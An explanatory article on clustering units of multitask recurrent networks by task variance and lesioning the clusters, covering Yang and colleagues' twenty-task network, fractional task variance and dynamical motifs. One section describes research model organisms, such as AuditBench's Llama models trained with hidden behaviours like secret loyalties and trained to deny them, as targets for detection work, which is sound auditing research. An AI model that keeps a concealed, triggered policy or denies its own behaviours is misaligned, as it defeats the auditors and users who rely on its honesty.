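# Clustering Units by Task Variance and Lesioning Them in Networks Trained on Many Tasks

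## What would it mean for a network trained on many tasks to have specialized units?

An artificial neural network is a computer program made of many simple units that pass numbers to one another along weighted connections. Each unit has a single activity value at any moment. Training gradually adjusts the weights until the network's outputs are close to the ones its trainers want. Researchers can train one network with a few hundred units to do twenty tasks. They can then ask, as neuroscientists do about the brain, whether each task has its own units, every unit serves every task, or the arrangement is somewhere in between.

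One way to find out whether a network has specialized units is to measure how strongly each unit responds in each task, group the units with similar profiles, then disable a group and see which tasks fail. Guangyu Robert Yang, Xiao-Jing Wang and colleagues did this in a 2019 *Nature Neuroscience* paper. They wanted to know why the brain has several areas. Yang gives their starting intuition in the Simons Foundation's *Multitasking Neural Networks Balance Specialization With Flexibility*: "because you need to specialize to do many tasks, you will have multiple areas." That is a reasonable guess, but in principle a network with random connections can solve several tasks by mixing all its inputs together, with no division of labour.

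### One network, twenty tasks

The network that Yang and colleagues built is recurrent, which means that its units send their activity back to one another. What a unit does now depends on what the others did a moment ago, so a stimulus can leave a trace in the network after it has gone. There are 256 recurrent units, and their activity follows this equation:

τ dr/dt = −r + f(W r + V u + b + noise)

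Here r is the list of 256 activities, u is the list of inputs from outside, W and V hold the connection weights, and b is a constant background input to each unit. The time constant τ is 100 milliseconds and the simulation moves in 20-millisecond steps, so at every step a unit keeps 80% of its old activity and takes 20% from the new input. The activation function f turns a unit's summed input into its activity. In the standard version of the network, f is softplus, log(1 + eˣ), which never goes below zero and has no upper limit.

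The network has three kinds of input. A single fixation input means "wait" while it is on, and in most tasks the network should respond when that input switches off. Two rings of 32 input units each carry the stimuli. Each unit prefers one direction around its ring, so a bump of activity at one place on the ring represents a direction such as 90°. The two rings represent different kinds of information, which could be the direction of a movement and a colour on a colour wheel. The remaining 20 inputs are rule inputs, one per task, and exactly one of them is on during a normal trial. For output, another ring of 32 units reports a direction, and one more unit signals that the network is still waiting. Yang and colleagues scored a trial as correct if the network waited as long as it should and then reported a direction within 36° of the right one.

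Most of the tasks come from experiments on animals. In Go, a stimulus appears on one of the rings while the fixation input is on, and when that input goes off the network must report the direction of the stimulus. Anti has the same stimuli and timing, but the right answer is the opposite direction, so a stimulus at 90° requires the answer 270°. Only the rule input distinguishes the two tasks. In a third task, DM 1 (for decision making), two stimuli appear together on the first ring, at least 90° apart, and the network must report the direction of the stronger one. In the hardest trials, the two strengths might be 1.01 and 0.99. Since the inputs are noisy, the network has to collect evidence over time, and it answered better when the stimuli stayed on longer.

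The other seventeen tasks are related to these. Some add a delay, so the network has to remember a direction that is no longer shown. Others present stimuli on both rings and require the network to ignore one of them, and four require it to decide whether two successive stimuli match. Yang and colleagues mixed all twenty tasks at random during training, and a single network learned to do them all well.

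A network's good performance is weak evidence of how it works. For example, the two tasks in which the network chooses between simultaneous stimuli while ignoring one ring had to appear five times as often as the rest during training. Without the extra practice, the network ignored the rule and added up the evidence from both rings, which still gave it close to 75% correct. Someone who looked only at the score might have thought the network had learned the task and was making some mistakes. Detecting the difference requires varying the stimuli cleverly or looking at the units.

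### What a unit responds to, and what it is needed for

A unit's selectivity is the degree to which it responds more in one task or condition than in others. *A geometric framework for understanding dynamic information integration in context-dependent computation* defines a unit as selective for a variable if it responds differently to the variable's different values. Yang and colleagues needed a measure that would work across twenty tasks, so they used task variance, which captures how much a unit's activity varies across stimuli within a task.

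Many units respond to more than one thing, which makes specialization harder to study. Neuroscientists say that a cell has mixed selectivity when it responds to combinations of variables or tasks rather than specializing in one. Tye, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Mixed selectivity*, explain this with an experiment in which an animal chooses between two cues after receiving a context signal that determines which choice brings a reward. A neuron with pure selectivity responds to the cue, whatever the context. A neuron with linear mixed selectivity responds to both cue and context, and its activity is a weighted sum of the two influences. If no weighted sum can reproduce the activity, the selectivity is nonlinear, as with a neuron that fires only when a certain cue and a certain context occur together.

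The idea met resistance at first. Earl Miller, a neuroscientist who helped to develop it, told MIT News in *Complex brain function depends on flexibility* that it went against the traditional hope of understanding the brain by working out "the one thing each neuron does." But recordings reported in *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks* (Rigotti, Barak and colleagues, 2013) showed that single neurons in the prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain that matters for flexible behaviour, respond to mixtures of several aspects of a task. Tye and colleagues wrote in 2024 that pure selectivity is the exception in most of the cortex. *A geometric framework for understanding dynamic information integration in context-dependent computation* found mixed selectivity in an artificial network too. About 21.6% of the units in its recurrent network, which processed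 colours and movements under different rules, responded to both the rule and the stimulus.

Intuitively, dedicated units suit a job that comes up often, while mixed units are more flexible. With mixed units, the parts of the network that read them can distinguish many combinations of conditions, and a system that learns new tasks can use its existing units for those tasks too. The Simons Foundation article describes a balance between the two, which seems right, but it leaves open where that balance falls in any particular network.

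Selectivity is also only a correlation, however well it is measured. A unit may be very active during Anti trials merely because it receives signals from the units that perform the task, even if no other part of the network relies on its output. To learn whether the network depends on a unit, researchers disable it and test the network again. Neuroscientists call this a lesion, after the injuries from which they learned much of what they know about the human brain, and machine-learning researchers call it ablation. It is easy to do in a simulated network, because the experimenter only has to set the unit's outgoing connections to zero and can restore them afterwards.

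The result of a single lesion can still be misleading. If disabling a group of units ruins Anti and leaves Go intact, the group may be specialized for Anti, or Anti may just be more fragile, so that any damage of that size would have ruined it first. A second lesion elsewhere that ruins Go and leaves Anti intact helps, because fragility alone cannot explain both results. This pattern is called a double dissociation, a term the psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber introduced in 1955.

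*Double dissociation of conditioning and declarative knowledge relative to the amygdala* (Bechara, Tranel and colleagues, 1995) gives a clear clinical example. People saw or heard several stimuli, some of them paired with another stimulus that provokes a bodily reaction by itself. A healthy person's body begins to react to the paired stimuli in advance, which researchers can measure as a change in the skin's electrical conductance, and the person can also say which stimuli were paired. A patient with damage to the amygdala on both sides of the brain learned which stimuli were paired but never acquired the bodily reaction. A patient with damage to the hippocampus on both sides acquired the reaction but could not learn which stimuli were paired, and a third patient, with damage to both structures, acquired neither. The study had only three patients, but the pattern is hard to explain if the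 two kinds of learning depend on the same tissue.

### Clusters and shared parts

Yang and colleagues separated two questions that are easy to confuse when "specialized" is treated as simply the opposite of "mixed." The first is whether the network is clustered, meaning that its units fall into groups with similar profiles across tasks. The second is whether it is compositional, meaning that it builds its tasks from parts that several tasks share. A network can be clustered, compositional, both, or neither.

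A network can be neither clustered nor compositional. The randomly connected network mentioned earlier would be an example, since it combines stimuli and rules in one large mixture from which the output for each task is read. A network can also be clustered without being compositional, if each task has a population of units that no other task uses. This would amount to twenty small, separate networks. The Go task and its delayed version would each have their own units for reading a direction, even though those units do the same thing in both tasks.

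A network's units could also specialize in processes that several tasks share. Four of the tasks, for example, are Go, Anti, and the versions of each in which the network must remember the direction through a delay. These would not need four separate groups of units. One group could hold a direction in memory and another could reverse it, and Delayed Anti would use both. The clusters would then correspond to processes rather than to individual tasks.

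The remaining possibility, compositional but not clustered, is the hardest to picture, and it matters most for anything that depends on finding clusters. Suppose one unit is active when the task requires memory and another when it requires reversal, and that we replace them with two mixed units. Mixed unit 1 has the activity of the memory unit plus half that of the reversal unit, and mixed unit 2 has half the activity of the memory unit plus all that of the reversal unit.

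| Task | Memory unit | Reversal unit | Mixed unit 1 | Mixed unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Delayed Go | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Anti | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Delayed Anti | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

In the mixed pair, going from Go to Delayed Go adds 1 to the first unit and 0.5 to the second. Going from Anti to Delayed Anti adds the same amounts. "Remember this" is still a separate part that the two delayed tasks share, but it is now a direction in the space of both activities instead of a single unit. Simple arithmetic recovers the original pair from the mixed one, so no information is lost. But neither mixed unit is specialized. Disabling either one impairs both memory and reversal, so an experimenter who tested the units one at a time would conclude that the network has no separate parts.

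Tye and colleagues make the same point geometrically. If each experimental condition is a point in the space of all the neurons' activities, introducing linear mixed selectivity rotates the shape the points form without adding dimensions, while nonlinear mixing changes the shape.

Compositionality therefore needs tests that do not rely on clusters. Yang and colleagues averaged the activity of all units in each task and found that the change from Go to Delayed Go was very similar to the change from Anti to Delayed Anti, much as in the table. They also gave a trained network a combination of rule inputs that it had never received, Anti plus Delayed Go minus Go, and it performed Delayed Anti well. The equivalent combination failed for the stimulus-matching tasks, so the network had learned some of the relations between its tasks but not others.

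Research on the brain has also moved towards studying such combinations of units. In *Building compositional tasks with shared neural subspaces* (2026), researchers recorded neurons in monkeys trained to switch between three related tasks. They found that information about the stimuli and the movements occupied the same subspaces in different tasks. A subspace is a set of directions in the space of all activities, and each direction may combine many cells. This is good evidence for shared parts, but it does not show whether individual neurons form clusters. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) also studies subspaces, using networks of 256 units trained on eleven tasks from the set of Yang and colleagues. It removes subspaces from these networks, whereas earlier work removed units.

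### Policies that a model does not show

So far the experimenter has known all the tasks because they chose them. With a large language model, the experimenter may not know every task the model has learned. For example, the model could have a concealed policy, which is a way of acting that it follows only in some conditions and does not show in ordinary testing. The input or situation that brings out the policy is its trigger.

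Researchers can produce such policies on purpose to test their detection methods. They call the resulting models "model organisms", after the fruit flies and mice used in biology. For *AuditBench* (2026), a team trained Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available language model from Meta, to play a fictitious assistant with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some of these, such as flattery, appear in many answers and are not concealed in the sense meant here. Others, such as a secret loyalty to some country, may appear only in particular contexts. The team also trained the models not to admit to their behaviours, which made them do so less often, so asking a model directly may not help. The alternative is to try many prompts in the hope that one triggers the behaviour, which *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes as resource-intensive.

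A concealed policy resembles one more task that the network has learned. If training gave the policy its own units, an investigator might notice a group with no role in any known task, or might disable that group to remove the policy without affecting anything else. But this argument relies on an analogy with small networks, and it fails if the policy depends on units that are also used for ordinary tasks.

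## How are units clustered by task variance and then lesioned?

Yang and colleagues reduced each unit's behaviour to a list of twenty numbers, one for each task, and used these lists to form the clusters that they lesioned. The whole procedure takes place after training, in seven steps:

1. Switch off the random noise in the recurrent units and run the network through many stimulus conditions of one task, enough to cover the range of possible stimuli. In DM 1, for example, the directions go all the way round the circle, and the strengths of the two stimuli range from almost equal to about 1.2 against 0.8.
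2. For each unit, take the variance of its activity across the conditions at each moment of the trial. Average these variances over time, leaving out the fixation period at the start, when no stimulus has appeared yet. The result is the unit's task variance for that task.
3. Do the same for all twenty tasks. Drop every unit whose twenty task variances add up to less than 0.001.
4. Divide each remaining unit's twenty values by the largest of them, so that every unit has a maximum of 1.
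5. Sort the units with an algorithm called k-means into 2 clusters, then into 3, and so on up to 30. Keep the number of clusters with the best silhouette score, which measures how well the clusters are separated.
6. Lesion one cluster by setting the outgoing weights of all its units to zero.
7. Test the network on every task and record how much its performance has changed. Then restore the weights and move on to the next cluster.

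Steps 1 to 5 measure selectivity, and only the lesions in steps 6 and 7 test what the network needs.

### Task variance

Written as a formula, the task variance of unit i in task A is

TVᵢ(A) = average over j and t of [rᵢ(j, t) − r̄ᵢ(t)]²

where rᵢ(j, t) is the unit's activity at time t in stimulus condition j, and r̄ᵢ(t) is its average activity at that time across all the conditions.

Task variance does not depend on which stimuli a unit prefers. A unit that is most active for a stimulus at 90° and another that is most active at 270° can have the same task variance. This is why the measure works for twenty tasks with such different designs, but it also means that two units in the same cluster may have quite different connections. The measure also does not distinguish between seeing, remembering and responding. A unit that represents only the direction of the response still has task variance,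 because the correct response depends on the stimulus.

Researchers can switch off the noise in a simulated network. When Yang and colleagues applied the same measure to recordings from monkeys, they had to average over many trials to reduce the noise. They also merged the experiment's 36 stimulus conditions into four because the estimates would otherwise have been too noisy. As a check, they shuffled the trial labels and recomputed the variance, which should be close to zero if there is little noise.

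Four conditions are also enough for a worked example. Suppose three units have the following activities in tasks A and B, and each activity stays constant throughout the trial, so averaging over time does not change its value.

| Unit | Activity in A | Activity in B | TV(A) | TV(B) | FTV(A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | the same in all conditions | 0.25 | 0 | +1 |
| 2 | 0, 0.4, 0, 0.4 | 0, 0.2, 0, 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.6 |
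| 3 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | undefined |

Unit 1 has an average activity of 0.5 in task A. Its activity in each condition differs from that average by 0.5, so its variance is 0.5 squared, or 0.25. In task B its activity never changes, so its variance is zero. Unit 2's activity varies in both tasks, but it differs from its average by twice as much in task A, so its variance there is four times as large.

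The last column is the fractional task variance, or FTV, which compares a unit's involvement in two tasks:

FTVᵢ(A, B) = [TVᵢ(A) − TVᵢ(B)] / [TVᵢ(A) + TVᵢ(B)]

A value of +1 means the unit varies only in task A, −1 means it varies only in task B, and 0 means it varies equally in both. For unit 2, the value is (0.04 − 0.01) / (0.04 + 0.01) = 0.6.

Because variance squares the differences, a moderate preference can produce a rather high FTV. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* counts a unit as specialized for one of two tasks if its FTV is above 0.5 or below −0.5. The unit's variance must then be more than three times as large in one task as in the other, which requires swings in activity only about 1.7 times as large. Unit 2 would qualify, even though it responds to the stimulus in both tasks. By this standard, 74% of the units in the paper's softplus networks were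 specialized for either Anti or DM 1. The paper also computes the variance only at the last time step of the stimulus, instead of averaging it over the trial.

### The units that drop out

Unit 3's activity is enough to identify whether the network is doing task A or B. But its activity does not depend on the stimulus, so its task variance is zero in both tasks and step 3 removes it. Yang and colleagues state that they exclude units selective purely for the rule or for time because these units have zero task variance. A unit that only tracks time has zero task variance because step 2 compares the conditions at each moment separately, and at any given moment the unit's activity is the same in all of them.

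This is a reasonable choice if the aim is to study how a network handles stimuli in different tasks. However, a unit like unit 3 may still be important, for example by suppressing the units that task B needs while the network is doing task A. The procedure would not discover this because it never lesions units outside the clusters. This limitation also matters for any search for hidden behaviour.

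Such a unit does show up in the average activities that Yang and colleagues used to compare Go and Delayed Go, since unit 3 averages 1 in one task and 0 in the other.

Which units drop out also depends on what the experimenter varies within a task. In the twenty-task network, the rule input is the same on every trial of a task, so a response to the rule alone creates no variance. In *A Dataset and Architecture for Visual Reasoning with a Working Memory*, Yang, Ganichev and colleagues (2018) applied the measure to a network that follows written instructions about sequences of simple images. The instructions could differ within each of its 44 tasks. For instance, one might concern the red object in the current image and another the most recent red object. They ran 256 examples of each task and computed the variance over instructions and images together, so a unit that responded only to the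 wording of the instruction could have a high task variance.

### Comparing two tasks

Twenty tasks make 190 pairs. For each pair, Yang and colleagues plotted a histogram of the FTVs of all units active in at least one of the two tasks. They grouped the histograms by shape into five typical patterns.

| Pattern | Shape of the histogram | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Disjoint | peaks at −1 and +1, few units between them | DM 1 and Anti |
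| Inclusive | strongly skewed towards one end | DM 1 and Delayed DM 1 |
| Mixed | one broad hump around 0 | DM 1 and Context DM 1 |
| Disjoint-equal | peaks at −1, 0 and +1 | Context DM 1 and Context DM 2 |
| Disjoint-mixed | many units at the ends, the rest spread between them | Category match and Category non-match |

Two tasks that use separate units should produce the disjoint pattern, and few units took part in both DM 1 and Anti. The pattern does not seem to be an accident of one network's training, since the histogram from a single network closely matched the average over twenty networks.

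Delayed DM 1 shows the two stimuli one after the other, so the network has to remember the first to compare it with the second. Every unit selective in DM 1 was also selective in Delayed DM 1. This inclusive pattern suggests that the simpler task uses a subset of the units that the longer one uses.

Context DM 1 and Context DM 2 are the two tasks in which the network must ignore one ring. The histogram for this pair has three peaks because one group of units is used only in the first task, another only in the second, and a third equally in both. DM 1 and Context DM 1 have a mixed relationship. The network bases its decision on the first ring in both tasks, and most units take part in both to varying degrees.

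In the last pair of tasks in the table, the network must judge whether two successive directions lie in the same half of the circle. It should respond in Category match if they do, and in Category non-match if they do not. Many units varied in only one of the two tasks. The others varied in both, but they did not form the narrow peak at zero that would indicate equal involvement.

Yang and colleagues describe the five patterns as an informal summary, with no numerical test for which one a pair fits. They also found that the histograms differ clearly from those of a randomly rotated copy of the same activity.

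An FTV of zero means that a unit's task variance is the same in both tasks, not that the unit is equally active in both. For example, a unit with activities 1, 2, 1, 2 in task A and 0, 1, 0, 1 in task B has a task variance of 0.25 in each and therefore an FTV of zero, although on average it is three times as active in A. *Decoding the Enigma* (2023), which uses task variance and FTV to study models of working memory, is therefore not quite right when it describes a unit with an FTV of zero as "equally active during both tasks."

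FTV also ignores the overall size of the variance. A unit with task variances of 0.25 and 0 has the same FTV as one with 0.0025 and 0. The histogram therefore shows how many units prefer a task, but not how strongly they respond during it.

Researchers can also use such a histogram to select units for a lesion without clustering. For the two Context DM tasks, Yang and colleagues used a version of the scale that runs from 0 to 1 and gives the share of a unit's combined variance that falls in Context DM 1. They put units with a share above 0.9 in one group, units below 0.1 in another, and units between 0.4 and 0.6 in a shared group. They left the remaining units ungrouped. This method works well for comparing two tasks chosen in advance, but examining the whole network requires all twenty values at once.

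### From profiles to clusters

A unit's profile is its twenty task variances. Yang and colleagues divided each profile by its largest value before clustering the units. In the worked example, unit 1 has the profile (0.25, 0) and unit 2 has (0.04, 0.01), so both prefer task A. A third, weak unit that varies only in task B might have the profile (0, 0.04). As points on a plane, unit 2 is 0.21 away from unit 1 but only 0.05 away from the third unit, which has the opposite preference. Without the division, a clustering algorithm would group the second and third units together because they are both weak.

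After the division, the profiles are (1, 0) for unit 1, (1, 0.25) for unit 2 and (0, 1) for the weak unit that prefers B. Unit 2 is now 0.25 away from unit 1 and 1.25 away from the weak unit, so the two units that prefer A belong together.

The disadvantage is that a barely active unit now counts as much as a very active one, so the choice of threshold in step 3 matters. A unit that varies in only one task passes if the standard deviation of its activity across conditions is a little over 0.03, compared with 0.5 for unit 1 in the example. According to Yang and colleagues, units below the threshold are driven mainly by noise, and the results do not depend strongly on the threshold's exact value. In the study with written instructions, they set the threshold ten times higher, at 0.01, and left out the tasks on which the network's accuracy was below 90%.

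K-means then clusters the units, treating their profiles as points in twenty-dimensional space. The experimenter chooses the number of clusters, k, and the algorithm starts with k provisional centres. It assigns each unit to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of its units, and repeats both steps until the assignments stop changing. K-means always returns k clusters, whether or not the data contain k natural groups.

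The silhouette score helps to choose k. For each unit, let d_intra be its average distance from the other units in its own cluster, and d_inter its average distance from the units in the nearest other cluster. If d_intra is the smaller of the two, the unit's score is

s = 1 − d_intra / d_inter

A unit whose average distance is 0.2 to the other units in its cluster and 0.8 to those in the nearest other cluster has a score of 0.75. If the two distances are equal, the score is 0, and the unit could just as well belong to the other cluster. The score of the whole clustering is the average over all units. If k is too large, the algorithm splits a natural group, and many units end up almost as close to the other half of the group as to their own. If k is too small, one cluster contains units with different profiles, which increases the distances within it.

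Yang and colleagues computed the silhouette score for every number of clusters, k, from 2 to 30 and chose the k with the highest score, which was about 15 in their example network. But even the highest score may be poor. The method also always returns at least two clusters, even if the units don't form any, because the silhouette score needs another cluster for comparison.

### Disabling a cluster

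A lesioned unit still receives its inputs and has an activity value at every moment, but that value no longer reaches the other recurrent units or the outputs. The experimenter lesions all the units in a cluster together for the whole trial and tests the network without further training.

This produces a second table, which shows how much performance in each task changes when each cluster is disabled. The first table shows how much each cluster varies in each task. If clusters contribute most to the tasks in which they vary most, the two tables should look alike. For example, disabling a cluster that varies mainly in the Anti tasks should harm performance in those tasks but not the others. Several clusters in Yang and colleagues' network roughly followed this pattern.

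The tables may not match, however, because task variance measures only the part of a unit's activity that changes with the stimulus, whereas a lesion removes all of the unit's output, including any constant part. A softplus unit whose summed input is zero still has an activity of about 0.69, and other units may depend on that constant output. So a unit could have no task variance in Go and still be necessary for it.

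In *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024) give a reason to expect some connection between a unit's variance and its usefulness in their networks. They penalized high activity during training. Any activity above zero therefore adds to the training loss, so a unit that keeps varying with the stimulus is probably helping with the task.

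### Dividing a task into periods

Averaging over the whole trial can hide what a unit does. Suppose that in Delayed Go one unit varies with the stimulus only while the network is remembering it, and another only while the network is responding. If each has a variance of 0.25 during its own period, and each period takes up a quarter of the time included in the average, both units have a task variance of 0.0625. Their values for Delayed Go therefore don't distinguish memory from response. Their values in other tasks may, but only if some of those tasks require one process without the other.

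In a side analysis, Yang and colleagues computed the variance separately for each period of a task. They found a cluster that was highly selective during the response but not during the stimulus, and that presumably helps generate the response. Driscoll and colleagues based their whole method on such periods.

They replaced each ring of 32 stimulus inputs with two numbers, the sine and cosine of the stimulus direction, each multiplied by the stimulus strength. This made their networks easier to analyse, but a pair of numbers cannot represent two stimuli at once, so the networks learned only 15 of the twenty tasks.

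A task period is a stretch of a trial during which the inputs stay constant apart from noise. Each trial begins with a context period, in which the network receives the rule but no stimulus. One or two stimulus periods follow, each with a memory period after it in many tasks, and the trial ends with a response period. When the inputs change, so do the network's dynamics, which are the way its activity changes from one moment to the next. Driscoll and colleagues were looking for dynamical motifs, recurring patterns of dynamics that carry out one computation, such as holding a direction in memory. A single trial may use several motifs in turn, so whole tasks were too coarse for finding them.

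They ran the network without noise in the recurrent units, as Yang and colleagues had, and computed each unit's variance across stimulus conditions in every task period except the first. They computed this variance through time instead of averaging it over time, because they were interested in how the activity develops. They arranged the results in a matrix with a row for each task period and a column for each unit, then divided each column by its largest entry.

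Ward's method groups the units into clusters by building a tree. Each unit starts as its own cluster. At each step, the algorithm merges the two clusters whose union adds the least to the variance within clusters, until one cluster is left. The tree records the order of the mergers, so units that join early have similar profiles. The experimenter then cuts the tree at some height, and each branch below the cut becomes a cluster.

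Driscoll and colleagues preferred the tree to k-means because the motifs appeared to form a hierarchy. The first division was between processing a stimulus and producing a response, and finer ones separated, for example, the stimulus periods of tasks like Go from those of tasks like Anti. When a tree is cut into fifteen clusters, they always fit inside the clusters from a two-way cut, which k-means doesn't guarantee because it finds each set separately.

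Applying the same method to the rows grouped the task periods. The response periods fell into different groups. The network used different units when it had to respond as soon as the stimulus arrived than when it responded from memory. A single value for each whole task would have blurred this difference by including activity before the response.

Driscoll and colleagues lesioned clusters the same way Yang and colleagues did. They disabled a cluster's units for the entire trial, even when the cluster was mainly active in one period.

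### How much depends on the experimenter's choices

Clustering with a tree still requires choosing the number of clusters, by deciding where to cut the tree. Driscoll and colleagues also used the silhouette score to choose this number, for between 3 and 40 clusters. In one network of 128 units, they labelled the clusters a to z, so a cluster had fewer than five units on average.

They acknowledge that the cut is arbitrary. In two of the six lesions they present, they joined neighbouring clusters from the same branch: t and u for remembering a category, and a and b for remembering a direction. Joining clusters seems sensible if the cut had split one functional group in two, but it also gives them some freedom to choose the group with the clearest result. Disabling both clusters together also does not show what either does alone.

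The range of cluster counts that the experimenter tries can also matter. *Winning the lottery with neural connectivity constraints* (2022) also builds a tree from the units' variances, but it computes the silhouette score for every possible division of the tree. This gave 33 clusters in a network of 2,500 units that had learned 84 tasks, more than Yang and colleagues could have found, because their search stopped at 30. There were 24 clusters in a network of the same size in which the researchers had restricted the connections between distant units. *Decoding the Enigma* reports 8 clusters in a model of working memory. These numbers shouldn't be compared as counts of each network's parts, because they come from different networks, tasks and algorithms.

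Some findings are more robust than the number of clusters. Driscoll and colleagues report that their clustering results were robust to the clustering method and to the network settings they explored. Any sensible method will usually group two units with almost the same profile, but a unit between two groups may move when the experimenter changes where the clusters are divided. Lesions can also help to reveal a bad division. If disabling either of two clusters harms the same tasks, they may be halves of one group. If disabling a single cluster harms two unrelated sets of tasks, it may be worth dividing that cluster and testing the halves separately.

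## What happened when clusters were lesioned in recurrent networks?

In most of the experiments, disabling a cluster impaired performance on a group of related tasks and had little effect on the others. Yang and colleagues lesioned each cluster of one example network in turn and tested all twenty tasks each time. They report about 15 clusters for this network in the text but number them from 1 to 12 in the figure showing the lesion results.

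One cluster specialized in the three Anti tasks: Anti, Delayed Anti, and RT Anti (in which the network must respond as soon as the stimulus appears). Two other clusters specialized in decisions between stimuli, one for the first ring and one for the second. Another cluster was selective in both immediate decisions and delayed ones, which require memory. Yang and colleagues concluded that the network uses some of the same units for memory and for decisions. However, they describe this cluster's selectivity, not the effect of lesioning it.

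The Anti cluster illustrates what the clusters seem to do. Go and Anti have the same stimuli and timing, so a cluster that only registered the stimulus would matter for both. The three Anti tasks differ in timing, but they all require the network to respond in the direction opposite to the stimulus, so the cluster presumably contributes this reversal.

The lesions mainly showed that the clusters served processes shared by several tasks more than they served individual tasks, and that a single task could involve units from several clusters. In the terms used earlier, the network was both clustered and compositional. Yang and colleagues report that the results held across networks trained independently with the same settings.

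### How the network ignores one ring

Yang and colleagues looked more closely at the circuit for Context DM 1 and Context DM 2, tasks in which the network must ignore one ring. The circuit consists of the three groups described earlier. Group 1 varies almost only in Context DM 1, group 2 almost only in Context DM 2, and group 12 (meaning "one and two") about equally in both.

The grouping measure is called FTV in the paper's methods, but the thresholds only make sense on the 0-to-1 scale in its figure. On the usual FTV scale, where equal variance gives 0, the shared units would be assigned to group 2.

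Disabling group 1 left the network unable to perform Context DM 1 but did not impair its performance on the other tasks. Disabling group 2 had the same effect on Context DM 2, making the results a double dissociation. Disabling group 12 impaired all the decision tasks, including those in which the network had nothing to ignore.

The connections between the groups help explain these results. The first ring connects strongly to group 1, with strengths that depend on stimulus direction, but it has no such connections to group 2. Group 12 receives direct input from both rings. Groups 1 and 2 each excite themselves, inhibit each other and excite group 12. All three groups connect to the output units.

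When measuring the connections between groups, Yang and colleagues included only pairs of units whose preferred input directions were less than 30° apart. Averaging over all pairs could have hidden the pattern, because the units in many pairs prefer quite different directions.

The rule inputs determine which group is active. The rule input for Context DM 2 has strong negative connections to group 1, and the one for Context DM 1 has strong negative connections to group 2. A trial of Context DM 1 therefore works roughly like this:

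1. The rule input for Context DM 1 suppresses group 2.
2. The stimuli on the first ring excite group 1, which suppresses group 2 further.
3. Group 1 passes its activity to group 12, which also receives direct input from both rings.
4. Group 12 settles on a direction, with the evidence from the first ring counting for more because group 1 has added to it.

Without group 1, the network could still perform DM 1, which is also a decision about the first ring. In DM 1 the second ring shows nothing, so the network has nothing to ignore, and the direct connections from the first ring to group 12 are probably enough. This suggests that the network needs group 1 to select the first ring over the second, not to process the first ring in general.

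The circuit also shows that a group can matter for a single task and still perform only one step of it. The lesion of group 12 shows that Context DM 1 also depends on units that serve other decisions, so the network does not have a separate module for that task, even though the lesion of group 1 alone might suggest one. Yang and colleagues traced this circuit in one example network, so other networks may differ in the details.

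### Fixed points and dynamical motifs

The wiring explains one pair of lesions, but Yang and colleagues had no general explanation for why lesions affect some tasks and spare others. Driscoll and colleagues looked for one in the network's dynamics. They proposed that a cluster carries out a dynamical motif, so lesioning the cluster harms the tasks that use that motif.

A network's state is the list of all its units' activities at one moment. While the inputs stay constant, the state may move towards a fixed point, where each unit's activity stays the same from one step to the next.

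A single unit is enough to show how fixed points can store information. Suppose the unit has no outside input, excites itself through a connection of weight w, and has an activation function that leaves positive values unchanged. Since a unit keeps 80% of its activity at each step, an activity of r becomes 0.8r + 0.2wr. If w is 0.5, that is 0.9r, so the activity shrinks towards zero and the starting value is lost. If w is 1, the activity stays at r, so every positive activity is a fixed point and the unit keeps its starting value.

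To remember a direction, a network needs a circular structure such as a ring attractor, which is a ring of fixed points that attracts nearby states. Once the state is on the ring, it doesn't drift along it, so its position preserves the direction. The rings in trained networks are approximate, but they hold a direction accurately enough for the delays in these tasks. Two separate fixed points are enough to remember which of two categories a stimulus belongs to.

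Driscoll and colleagues first studied a network that had learned only Delayed Go, a task they call MemoryPro. Before the stimulus, the network's state rests at a fixed point in the centre of a ring. The stimulus pushes the state away from the centre in a direction that depends on the stimulus. When the stimulus disappears, the state moves onto the ring and stays there. The inputs are identical before and after the stimulus, so the fixed points must be too. The network retains the direction because the stimulus has left its state in a different place.

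The network must also avoid responding too early. It can store a value without outputting it because the output is a weighted sum of the units' activities, and some changes in activity cancel out in that sum. For example, suppose the output is one unit's activity minus another's. If both activities are 0.7, the output is 0, but the pair still stores the value 0.7. If the second unit's activity then drops to 0, the output becomes 0.7.

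Similarly, during the delay, the ring lies in directions that have no effect on the output. When the fixation input switches off, the ring rotates into directions that affect the output, and the network produces the stored direction.

To check that this was one ring and not two, Driscoll and colleagues changed the inputs from those of the memory period to those of the response period in steps of 5%, and located the fixed points at each step. They found a ring at every step, and it moved smoothly from one position to the other. They used the same test to compare tasks. If the relevant fixed points change smoothly as one rule input gradually replaces another, the two tasks share a motif. A sudden jump suggests that they don't, but this evidence is weaker because, as the researchers note, a different path between the inputs might have avoided the jump.

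A network trained on both Delayed Go and Delayed Anti used the same ring for both tasks. While the stimulus was present, the rule input determined which of two stable fixed points the state approached. After that, the state's position on the ring depended on the response direction, so a stimulus at 90° in Delayed Anti led to the same part of the ring as a stimulus at 270° in Delayed Go.

Networks are unlikely to share motifs just because they have too few units to keep the tasks apart. Driscoll and colleagues tested this by training networks that were nearly ten times larger, without any noise, and these shared motifs too.

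### Motifs in a network with fifteen tasks

The networks trained on 15 tasks reused several motifs. Several tasks that require memory of a direction used the same ring attractor. Category match and Category non-match shared a pair of fixed points for remembering the first stimulus's category, which is the half of the circle it was in. During the delay after that stimulus, the network stored the category but not the exact direction, which the tasks no longer required.

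These two tasks also shared the dynamics that sort the stimulus into a category. The network has an unstable fixed point near the boundary between the categories. After any small displacement from this point, the state moves further away, to one side of the boundary or the other.

Before the stimulus appears, the rule input has already moved the network to a particular region of its state space. Driscoll and colleagues found that when the network started two tasks from closer states, its activity also tended to move in more similar directions once the same stimulus arrived. The network started Anti far from where it started RT Go, a task in which it responds towards the stimulus immediately, and its activity in the two tasks moved in largely separate subspaces. As the researchers changed one rule input into the other, the relevant fixed point jumped.

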